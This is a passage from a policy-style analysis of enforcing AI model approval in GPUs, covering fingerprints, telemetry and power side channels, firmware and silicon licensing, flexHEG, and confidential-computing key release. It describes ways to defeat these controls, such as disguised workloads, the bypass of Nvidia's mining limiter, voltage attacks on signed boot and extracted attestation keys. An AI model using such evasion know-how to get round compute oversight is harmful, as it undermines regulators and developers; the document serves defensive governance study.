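Both of the newer fingerprints need access to the model's internal state at each layer. A certifier with the model file can get this easily, but a GPU's firmware would first have to work out which blocks of numbers were layers and then run the test sentences through them. The user's software might not present the model in a form that allowed this.

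Fingerprints are probably more useful for deciding which models need approval, because they can help identify the model a derivative was made from, even after heavy fine-tuning. The certifier could then test the derivative itself.

### What timing, memory and power reveal

A verifier can also observe the GPU from outside, without reading the weights. Monfared and colleagues designed four such tests for cases where neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. In three of them, the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle: a search for a number with a particular hash, a long chain of calculations that it must do in order, or a set of large matrix multiplications. If the GPU is busy with something else, it takes longer to answer.

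Their fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory:

1. The verifier fills a large part of the memory with random data, which the operator can't compress.
2. At unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart, it sends the GPU a new random number.
3. The GPU combines this number with the stored data in a calculation that reads the memory in an unpredictable order.
4. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, the answer arrives late.

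On an Nvidia H100 with 60 GB of test data, the delay was over 350 milliseconds, long enough to tell the two cases apart easily. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter language model alongside the test, it pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory and the delay appeared. On an older T4 GPU, a model using about 9 GB slowed the hash puzzles more than one using about 2 GB.

These tests measure how heavily someone is using a GPU but do not identify which model is running. An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so 60 GB of test data leaves about 20 GB, enough for a model with over 30 billion weights at 4 bits each. The memory test could therefore limit the size of a hidden model, but it would also take three quarters of the memory away from honest customers. The memory test barely slowed models that fitted in the remaining space, whereas the puzzles used more power and noticeably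 slowed them.

The researchers tried a few simple ways of cheating, such as keeping the data off the GPU, and could still detect the delay. They did not test the method against an operator who adapted to the measurements, and they gave no rates of false alarms or missed violations. Their results show that the signal exists, but a regulator couldn't yet use them to set a threshold.

Other studies have measured how well such signals distinguish between kinds of work. When Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the field in April, nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against operators who disguised their work. Two studies have since done so:

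- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the counters built into Nvidia GPUs, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. Across nine types of GPU, their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a 3.06% false-positive rate. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The method also assumes that the operator can't falsify the counters.
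- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables, so they didn't have to trust its counters. From five seconds of current, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen before. They caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises. The fourth reduced this to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, until they added a rule that raised it to at least 98%.

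These results are good, but they would mostly help enforce limits on training. A cloud host might also use them to notice customers fine-tuning models where its terms forbid it. For an approval check, the useful part is telling inference from non-AI work, since an allowlist has to exempt jobs such as weather simulations. Even then, the chip would have to let a job run for a few seconds before stopping it.

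Physical signals are unlikely to reveal the alterations that matter most. A copy with its safeguards stripped usually has the same layers and array sizes as the original, so the GPU does the same operations in the same order. The values in the arrays differ, which may affect the current slightly, but none of these studies tried to distinguish an original from its altered copy. A quantised copy uses less memory and often different kernels, so this method could well flag it even though it is harmless, while missing a copy without safeguards.

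### Hosts that cooperate and hosts that hide

Recognising a model is much easier when the host declares it. A host that serves an open-weight model to the public knows which file it loaded. It can publish the hash, keep the signature and let an auditor inspect its servers. If the host rents out whole machines, the customer has to declare the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that customers could use confidential computing to prove specific facts about their workloads without revealing their code or data.

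An auditor can then check the declaration, for example by rerunning a random sample of past requests on the declared model and comparing the answers, allowing for small numerical differences between GPUs. If a host used another model for 1% of its logged requests, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the host could leave those requests out of the log.

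An independent measurement can help find undeclared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current during its declared work, then used a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector needed no examples of cheating and flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test covered one small model on one GPU, and the methods used to disguise the training did not adapt to the detector. At the same false-alarm rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so the auditor would need an easy way to dismiss most of them.

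Kimpson also found that the method can fail without warning. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording the declared work, the detector can learn to treat training as normal, and it then misses hidden training. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with work it should flag.

How much the party running a model can hide depends partly on who controls the machine. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a tenant, who rents GPUs and controls only the software on them, from an operator, who owns the hardware. A tenant's host can take its own readings of the GPU, and the tenant has few ways to falsify them. An operator controls the machine and everything it reports, unless the hardware protects the readings.

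No existing method can reliably identify a model whose operator wants to hide it. Hashes and signatures need the original file, fingerprints need access to the model's internals, and outside measurements mostly reveal the kind of work the chip is doing. A chip could avoid having to recognise disguised models by running only signed weights on signed kernels. However, it would then refuse every kernel that a researcher had just written, including those for weather simulations. A cloud host could reasonably offer this as a locked mode for serving approved models, but few buyers of GPUs for general computing would accept it.

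## Where the check would sit: driver, firmware or silicon

A vendor could put a model-approval check in the driver, the firmware or the chip's own circuits. The lower layers are harder for a machine's owner to alter, but a check there takes the vendor longer to deploy. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four ways of adding rules to AI chips: software, firmware, an extra device fitted to existing machines, and circuits built into new chips. The table adapts this comparison to a model check, with the driver as the software option.

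| Layer | What it could check | Who can change it | How soon | Chips already sold | Attackers it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Weights as programs copy them to the GPU | Anyone who administers the machine | Next driver release | Yes, if the owner updates | Casual users, and customers of a host that controls the driver |
| Firmware | Weights in GPU memory, commands from the driver | The vendor, which holds the signing key | Once the vendor writes and signs an update | Yes, if the owner installs it | Most companies, but probably not experts with physical access |
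| Added device | Whatever memory or traffic it can read | Whoever may sign its updates | Sooner than new silicon | Yes, one machine at a time | Depends on how hard it is to remove |
| New silicon | Operations, and possibly weights | Nobody, apart from any updatable rules | Roughly 4 to 8 years to displace older chips | No | Perhaps well-funded groups; states are doubtful |

### A check in CUDA

The forum post's preferred place for the check is the next version of CUDA, but CUDA has several parts. Programmers build GPU programs with a toolkit. When a program runs, it calls a CUDA library that comes with the driver. The library passes the work to a module inside the operating system, which passes it to the GPU.

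Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel module since 2022, so anyone could remove a check there by deleting a few lines and compiling their own version. A check inside the CUDA library would be harder to remove because the library's source is closed, but the user could still alter the library because it is a file on their computer. AMD publishes most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, as open source.

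People could avoid a check in a new driver by keeping their old one, which would still work on the GPUs it supports and which Nvidia has no way to recall. Programs built with an older toolkit also generally run on newer drivers, so a check only in the next toolkit would miss every program already built. Some programs run language models on Nvidia GPUs through Vulkan, a graphics interface, and never call CUDA. To cover all of these programs, the check would have to be in a part of the driver they share.

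A driver check makes more sense when a cloud host controls the driver. Many hosts run customers' software in containers, which share the host's operating system and therefore its driver, so customers can't replace it. But a customer who rents a whole virtual machine with its own GPU usually installs the driver and could leave the check out. Ansari rates access control by cloud providers, including refusal to deploy unlicensed models, as deployable today. This kind of control requires no change to the chip.

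### Nvidia's limiter for cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict a particular use of its GPUs. During the graphics-card shortage of 2020 and 2021, cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of its RTX 30 gaming cards. In 2021 Nvidia introduced Lite Hash Rate, a limiter that it first used on the RTX 3060 and later added to other cards, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*. The limiter detected the kind of mining used for Ethereum, then popular to mine on GPUs, and closely related currencies. It cut mining performance by about half, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*.

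The first version of the limiter failed because Nvidia accidentally released drivers without it. Nvidia withdrew them, but miners had already shared copies. Nvidia then introduced an updated limiter. Developers of mining software recovered the lost speed in stages, and after about a year they had fully bypassed the limiter on the RTX 3080 Ti, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that one company's software restored full speed on all but two of the limited models.

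Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia soon released drivers without the limiter. In a test described in PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed on an older branch of Ethereum from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second. By then, mining was unprofitable even at the higher speed.

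TechPowerUp argues that the limiter failed to improve the supply of cards, and that the crash in cryptocurrency prices and Ethereum's change ended the shortage. That seems broadly right, although nobody knows how many more cards miners would have bought without the limiter. It did slow people who used ordinary mining software, at least for some months.

A model check in the driver would have some of the same weaknesses. One skilled group could develop a bypass that everyone else could download. The vendor could also accidentally disable the check with one bad release. A strict allowlist would give many harmless people a reason to look for a bypass, including hobbyists who want to run their own fine-tuned models. Malicious users could then use whatever bypass they found.

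A model check would be harder to get right than the mining limiter. Ethereum mining is one public algorithm that runs for hours, while an approved model and a copy with its safeguards removed can run the same kernels in the same order. Slowing the work down is also less useful against misuse. A miner at half speed earns about half as much and may stop buying cards, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack will probably wait twice as long for the answer.

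A check for cloud hosts could have some advantages over the mining limiter. The limiter ran on gaming cards in private homes, where Nvidia had little control after the sale. A check for cloud hosts could draw on contracts, inspections and the host's control of its machines. An allowlist would also refuse any workload it didn't recognise, whereas the limiter let unrecognised workloads run at full speed.

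### How signed firmware works

Firmware is harder to replace than a driver because the chip can verify it before running it. This process, called signed boot or secure boot, works roughly as follows:

1. The vendor creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and stores the other, the public key, in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite.
2. The vendor writes the firmware, computes its hash and signs the hash with the secret key.
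3. When the chip starts, a small built-in program reads the firmware and computes the hash again.
4. The program uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash. If it doesn't, the firmware doesn't run.
5. On chips with rollback protection, the program also compares the firmware's version number with a minimum stored in secure memory. It rejects versions that are too old, even if the vendor signed them.

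Nvidia's H100 already has much of what such a check would need. Ansari describes keys fused onto the GPU at manufacture and a boot process that verifies signed firmware. Google also uses a hardware mechanism to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised, according to CNAS (2024). Unlike Google, which wants its check to work, some users would try to defeat an approval check.

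A firmware check would most naturally run on the chip's existing control processors. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small processor cores based on RISC-V, an open chip design. Some of these cores make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver and can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. New firmware could make this processor hash the weights after the driver loaded them, compare the hashes with a signed manifest, and keep the main cores idle if the hashes didn't match.

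Hashing the weights would delay each start. A model with 35 billion weights at 16 bits each fills 70 GB of memory, so if the control processor hashed 1 GB a second, a speed chosen only for illustration, the delay would be 70 seconds. That is tolerable for a service that runs for weeks, but annoying for a researcher who restarts a model every few minutes.

The firmware would also have to stop programs from changing the weights after the check, and to check any adapters. An adapter is a small file of extra weights, often produced by fine-tuning, that the serving software applies alongside the original model. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so a check that ignored adapters would pass a model whose behaviour had changed.

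A firmware check could be added to many chips already in use, which is its main advantage over new silicon, but the vendor has to write and sign the update and the owner has to install it. Rollback protection can't force the first installation, because the chip raises its minimum version only when it runs the updated software. An owner who doesn't update keeps the old rules, at least until they need a security fix or a driver that requires newer firmware.

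Experts with physical access can also defeat some signed-boot systems. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb a chip's voltage as it verifies a signature, so it accepts firmware the vendor never signed. Designers can make such attacks harder by repeating the verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes operating licences in firmware as possible on current chips but very unlikely to withstand attacks by states. It suggests adding security cameras or other ways to detect tampering, which is feasible in a data centre but not in a private home.

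### Offline licensing

Silicon designed for the purpose could enforce rules more reliably, but most designs would control whether a chip can compute and how much, rather than which models it runs. In offline licensing, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a chip needs a licence for a fixed amount of work, which a meter on the chip counts. When the licence runs out, a throttle slows or stops the chip until the operator supplies another. The operator can carry the licence to the chip as a file, so the chip doesn't need a constant internet connection.

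The licence needs protection against forgery and reuse. The provider signs it, and the chip verifies the signature with a public key in memory that the owner can't change. Each licence has a higher number than the last, so the chip can reject old ones. Each licence also includes the chip's identity number, so an operator can't use it on other chips. The meter and throttle need protection too, because even a valid licence can't limit use correctly if the chip miscounts.

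The meter could count arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy or clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for counting clock cycles, which are fairly easy to count securely and roughly track the number of operations in training. The memory meter would record how many bytes of weights entered the chip, but two models of the same size would produce the same count.

Licensing has commercial precedents such as Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some features of chips they already have. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a version for AI chips. Ansari reports that a GPU under this scheme would drop to 1% of its performance when the licence expired. An answer that normally took 10 seconds would take nearly 17 minutes, a much stronger deterrent than the mining limiter, which halved mining speed.

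O'Gara and colleagues based their report on an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They left some basic questions open, including whether existing secure boot is strong enough to protect licences and how to verify licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. In Ansari's later ratings, licensing built on security features that vendors already sell is "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. A version that could withstand attacks by states still requires research and development, as do off-switches built into the chip.

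A licence also gives whoever issues it the power to stop the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an alternative in which a known group of the owner's chips approves licence requests and an outside verifier monitors those chips' communications. The verifier could see how many licences the owner issued but couldn't veto them. This might suit an agreement between governments, but it wouldn't make a chip refuse to run anything.

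### Thousands of locks on one chip

A single licence circuit gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block handles a simple but essential job, such as some of the addition or the routing of data, and does it only while it has an allowance left:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its allowance to zero and generates a random number.
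2. The chip's owner sends this number to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block verifies the signature with a public key wired into its circuits and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations fail.

Suppose a licence adds 10 operations. A real licence would add enough for days of work, but a small number makes the process easier to follow.

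| Event | Allowance afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chip powers on | 0 | The block does no work |
| The owner supplies a valid licence | 10 | The block can start |
| An approved model uses 4 operations | 6 | All 4 run |
| A copy without safeguards uses 4 operations | 2 | All 4 run |
| The owner submits the same licence again | 2 | The block rejects it, because its random number has changed |
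| The approved model requests 3 operations | 0 | 2 run and the block stops the third |
| The chip restarts | 0 | The owner needs a new licence |

The block counts operations and has no information about the weights, so it lets either the approved model or the altered copy run until the allowance runs out. A valid licence therefore shows only that somebody authorised the chip to compute, and the owner can use the licence to run any model. Petrie suggests licences for specific model weights as future work.

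To make this a model-approval check, a designer would have to add a component that recognises the weights and releases the allowance only if they belong to an approved model. This would lose some of the benefit of having thousands of blocks, because an attacker wouldn't need to defeat them if they could get that one component to accept an unapproved model.

Petrie and Aarne describe another way to connect licences with what a chip runs. The authority could renew a chip's licence only after auditors received evidence that its recent work followed the rules. For example, a cloud host might send records of the models it had served, and lose its next licence if the records showed an unapproved one. This would work on existing chips with modified firmware. But the unapproved model would run until the current licence expired, and the auditors would need good evidence, which is hard to get from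 a host that hides its work.

Petrie's design looks strong as a lock on the whole chip, though. An attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Petrie recommends putting several different block designs on each chip, so that one flaw doesn't open every block. Some would use signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, and some would use no cryptography. Varying the designs is sensible because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that vendors typically can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture.

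Petrie mainly wants to stop a well-funded group, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. Running a trained model takes far fewer. A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up about 500 GB, which fits on one server with eight 80 GB chips. Altering thousands of blocks on each of those eight chips would still be very hard, but a malicious user would have little reason to try as long as they could rent a licensed server and load any model they liked.

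The licensing system would also take a lot of work to run. In Petrie's example, a million chips each have 1,000 blocks, and each block needs two licences a day, so the authority would have to issue two billion licences a day. Anyone who stole the authority's secret keys could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie proposes secure backups, separate keys for different batches of chips and a rule that several parties must cooperate to use a key. Licences that last for days would give operators time to deal with a network failure.

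### FlexHEG's Guarantee Processor

The flexHEG design comes closer to what a model check needs, because it includes a processor that can inspect the work itself. An early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. To meet these conditions, Petrie and Aarne propose a Guarantee Processor, which monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the rules, and a Secure Enclosure, which protects the processor and the chip from physical tampering.

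The Guarantee Processor could read the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters or power use. Memory is the most useful of these for checking a model, because the processor could hash the weights or run a more tolerant comparison. In the most secure version, which Petrie and Aarne call the Interlock design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a buffer that the Guarantee Processor can access. The processor could then hold back a model until it had verified the approval.

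The rules could be updated only if enough of the designated parties signed the change. An authority could add newly approved models this way, or start by accepting only signed files and later accept derivatives. The design would give a recognition method better access to the model and protect the result from tampering, but it wouldn't solve the recognition problem.

Ansari compares this design with Petrie's security blocks. One enclosed processor is easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose by passing all its data through that processor. A third option is to adapt the performance counters already in GPUs. Ansari considers this the cheapest and weakest option, because vendors designed the counters for debugging.

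The enclosure could either show signs of tampering or respond to it. A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler and may be enough where inspectors visit regularly. A tamper-responsive one would disable the chip before an attacker could get past the rules. Comparable enclosures already protect some cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 security standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, although somebody broke an older IBM model. AI chips would be harder to enclose because they produce so much heat.

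Petrie and Aarne also consider adding the processor to machines already in use, for example through a spare expansion slot or by replacing the network controller. Nvidia lets other companies' devices access GPU memory directly, so the processor might be able to read the weights. But Nvidia's current confidential-computing mode blocks that access, and a skilled owner might feed the processor false data. Somebody would also have to install one in every machine and make sure it stayed there.

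### How long new silicon would take

For circuits built into the chip, Petrie and Aarne estimate that vendors would need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs. The previous generation of chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if vendors started in December 2026, it would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment.

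Both estimates are probably too short for a model-approval check, because a chip that is too slow to train a competitive frontier model can still run a finished one well. Cloud hosts and private owners could therefore keep using older chips for inference long after the leading developers had replaced theirs.

Vendors that want a check within a year or two would have to put it in firmware, with a driver that the cloud host controls. This would make a cooperative host's refusals consistent and stop many of its customers from running unapproved models, provided the firmware could recognise those models. Putting the check in silicon would help mainly against owners willing to tamper with their own machines. Building a fixed model check into a chip would be premature before anyone has a reliable way to recognise a model's derivatives, but a vendor could include a protected, updatable processor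 and add the check later.

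## Encrypting the weights so that only approved hardware can open them

A developer can avoid the recognition problem by encrypting its own model and giving the decryption key only to machines that meet its conditions, rather than relying on chips to refuse bad models. The chips will still run anything else, but the encrypted file is useless without the key.

For this to work, a machine, often in another country, has to prove to the developer what it is running. It also has to keep its owner from copying the weights once it has decrypted them.

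### How a machine proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program or a whole virtual machine from the rest of the computer and from whoever administers it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that even the core of the operating system can't read a TEE's memory, and that debugging tools don't work inside it.

AI workloads need protection on the GPU as well as the CPU, the server's main processor. The GPU does most of the computation, and an attacker who could read its memory could copy the weights, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Nvidia's H100, in 2023, was the first GPU to support confidential computing. It controls access to its memory rather than encrypting it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems also encrypt traffic between GPUs in hardware, according to *Benchmarking Confidential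 Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). When elsiejang1 surveyed the public documentation, Nvidia's chips appeared to be the only ones used by American frontier developers with confidential computing built in. AMD's GPUs depended on the CPU for it, and Google's and Amazon's own AI chips lacked an equivalent.

Remote attestation provides the proof. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it has loaded. It then signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A distant party can check the signature and compare the measurement with the one it expects.

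Checking the serving software before releasing the key is much easier than recognising a model from its weights. The developer chooses the software in advance, so it is reasonable to require an exact match, and the customer has to cooperate to get the key.

### From challenge to key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process for a model that runs on somebody else's servers. With a few details from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it works like this:

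1. The developer builds the serving software, records its measurement and encrypts the weights. It also writes a policy that lists the software and hardware it will accept.
2. The host starts a TEE with this software and copies in the encrypted weights.
3. A verifier sends the TEE a new random number, known as a challenge.
4. The software creates a temporary pair of keys. The CPU signs a report that covers the challenge, the measurement and the temporary public key, and the GPU signs a report on its own state.
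5. The verifier checks the signatures, the firmware versions and the measurement against the policy. It also checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of the certificates.
6. If everything matches, the key broker, a service that holds the model's key, encrypts that key with the temporary public key. Only this TEE can read the result.
7. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

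The CPU's report matters more than the GPU's. Intel notes that a GPU's TEE relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data that passes between them. A false CPU report can therefore undermine the whole process.

The table shows how a broker that followed these steps would respond to six requests.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software, GPU in confidential mode | Key released | Everything matches the policy |
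| The same software with its safety filter deleted | Refused | The measurement has changed |
| Yesterday's valid report, sent again | Refused | It contains an old challenge |
| Approved software, GPU in ordinary mode | Refused | The policy doesn't accept this GPU state |
| Another machine's valid report, passed on by an impostor | Key released, but the impostor can't read it | Only the other machine can decrypt it |
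| A false report, signed with a key stolen from a genuine chip | Key released | The signature is valid |

A customer who deletes the filter loses the key. This is an advantage over a model-approval check, which doesn't cover the software around the weights. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, discusses making every request pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logs. A developer could do this by approving only serving software that includes them. The software could also block prefilling, which an approval check would miss.

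Using a TEE doesn't require anyone to install a filter, though. Some companies use TEEs to hide customers' data from the host and even from the developer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere does this. Without a filter inside the TEE, hiding the data would also hide misuse.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. The manifest is a file that identifies a model's weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. It is signed by both the developer and a custodian, who runs the key broker. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes it as the reverse of ordinary confidential computing because it "protects the model from the customer."

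OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The company also says that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds matter because a measurement is useful to outsiders only if they can confirm which source code produced it.

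The public materials test much less than this. The suite's 91 tests cover the manifest's signatures, the rules for releasing a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derivatives. All of them use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of GPU reports. The public demonstration runs the broker and the serving software in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key.

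In Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes a run of the demonstration in which the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The run used neither a model nor a trusted execution environment (TEE). Outsiders can therefore check that the code makes the right decision when the evidence is genuine. They have to rely on OPAQUE's account for the hardware, so a developer would itself have to test the machines it planned to use.

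The standard also covers withdrawing a model. A broker can easily refuse new requests, but a machine that is already serving the model has the key in memory. Weight Custody Manifest therefore requires the machine to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop serving the model and erase the key if it misses a renewal. With a 24-hour interval, for example, a withdrawn model could keep running for up to a day. The renewal requirement would come close to providing the control OpenAI had when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. But the software needs a reliable clock, and Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the machine has erased the key from memory.

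The developer also has to keep its list of approved software up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the broker still accepted an old version with a known flaw, attackers could start that version and use the flaw to obtain the weights. Even the current version could be unsafe if it has a function that exports the decrypted weights. Attestation would not catch this, because it only confirms that the machine is running the approved software.

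### The AMD SEV-SNP proof of concept

In a comment on *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, the author calls the SEV-SNP prototype a detailed proof of concept for GPU-level compliance but leaves the explanation to a possible later post.

SEV-SNP's capabilities limit what any such prototype could show. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, notes that SEV-SNP doesn't natively protect GPU memory but can supply the CPU's part of the evidence in a system with an H100. A prototype could therefore prove to a remote party that a virtual machine had started a program that checks a model's certificate before loading the model.

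That would be useful for a host that wanted to show it served only approved models, but it wouldn't make a GPU refuse to run unapproved ones. A customer could still run an unapproved open-weight model in an ordinary virtual machine without the checking program, and wouldn't need a key because the weights are already readable. The forum proposal would need the GPU or its driver to require an attestation report before running any model, and SEV-SNP doesn't enforce that.

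### How secure these environments are

The last row of the table describes the most serious kind of failure. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. A customer with an extracted key could sign a false description of an approved machine, send it to the broker, receive the model's key on an unprotected machine and copy the weights.

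*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that this threat is realistic. It describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD gives these chips a different signing key for each firmware version, so that a machine with outdated firmware can't pass as an updated one. The attack extracts the root secret behind those keys, which would let someone make a vulnerable machine appear fully updated. The paper demonstrates this only on Milan, so a developer could stop accepting Milan servers, but that would exclude honest customers who own them.

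Other attacks require access to the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, cites TEE.fail, a 2026 attack that uses a device placed between a processor and its memory, and BadRAM, a 2025 attack on the way TEEs address memory. Nvidia's GPUs have had less public scrutiny. A reader of the forum post relayed an expert's view that Nvidia's version probably hasn't been tested much and may well contain a flaw that specialists could find.

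Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which exploit indirect clues such as timing. According to elsiejang1, RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights recommended TEEs for the most dangerous models only if the TEEs resisted physical attack, and noted that GPUs did not yet resist it. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

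How much this matters depends on who has the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes confidential cloud services as essentially joint products of hardware vendors and cloud operators. A large cloud host can guard its buildings and has a reputation to lose, so a customer renting its servers has little chance of attaching a device to them. But NVIDIA's reference architecture and OPAQUE's standard are also meant for customers who run a developer's model on their own premises, where the people the developer is trying to keep out control physical access to the servers.

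### Whether locked weights are still open

Key release restricts only models whose developers choose to use it. Moonshot AI and Z.AI publish unencrypted weights, which a GPU will run without a key even with every confidential-computing feature switched on. Encryption also can't help with models that people have already downloaded. It therefore does nothing about the models that prompted the forum proposal, unless their developers decide to encrypt future versions.

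A single leaked copy of the decrypted weights would end the protection for that model. Suppose each customer's site has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year (an invented figure), and that leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 20 sites and over 99% with 1,000. Because the risk grows with the number of sites, key release suits a few well-guarded cloud hosts much better than thousands of customers.

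Publishing the encrypted weights would add to the risk. An attacker would need only a leaked key, typically 32 bytes long, instead of having to smuggle out hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key to protect too many copies. They also warn that attackers may steal encrypted weights and keep them until someone finds a way to decrypt them.

However, even a temporary lock could be useful. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber performance. If that gap persists, a lock that protects a leading model for six months may cover most of the time before attackers could download a model with similar cyber capabilities instead of stealing one.

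Users of a locked model would lose much of what makes open weights valuable. They could still download it, but could run it only on approved machines and adapt it only in ways the developer allowed. A safety researcher couldn't inspect its parameters without special permission. The developer could approve a program that fine-tuned the model inside the TEE, but would then have to decide which changes were acceptable, which brings back the problem of approving derivatives.

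Locked weights are better understood as a less restrictive way to release a closed model. A hospital could run the model in its own building instead of sending patient records to the developer through an ordinary API. The developer would take on more risk of theft than if it kept the weights on its own servers, but much less than if it published them.

### The case for governed access

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for a middle way between unrestricted release and closed models. People would still share weights widely, but the hardware that ran them would provide evidence of how they were used. The argument starts from unequal access to computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions with GPUs. Countries that can't train their own large models can download and adapt other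 people's. If governments restrict those downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unmonitored tools, foreign cloud services or providers outside Western rules.

The evidence for this displacement is suggestive but indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that buyers will work to get around restrictions, but the restrictions were on chips, so the case also counts against a plan that depends on governed chips. Gomes also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, but breaking an employer's rule takes much less effort than obtaining a restricted model.

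Gomes proposes three initial rules for chips with TEEs or flexHEG-style processors:

- Chips would keep signed records of training runs above a certain size.
- The most capable models would run only on attested machines, with protection against unauthorised copying.
- Chips would check in periodically, and those that missed a check-in would lose some capabilities without shutting down.

Only the second rule would directly control who could run a finished model. It would bind the model to particular machines, so not everyone could download and run it. That restricts how people deploy models, although Gomes says the rules don't. For the rule to work, the developer would also have to encrypt the weights, or the chips would have to recognise an unencrypted copy. The supporting technology is at an early stage. Keyfort, one of the two systems Gomes cites, moved protected programs between machines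 with at most 16 KB of stored state, while a large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes.

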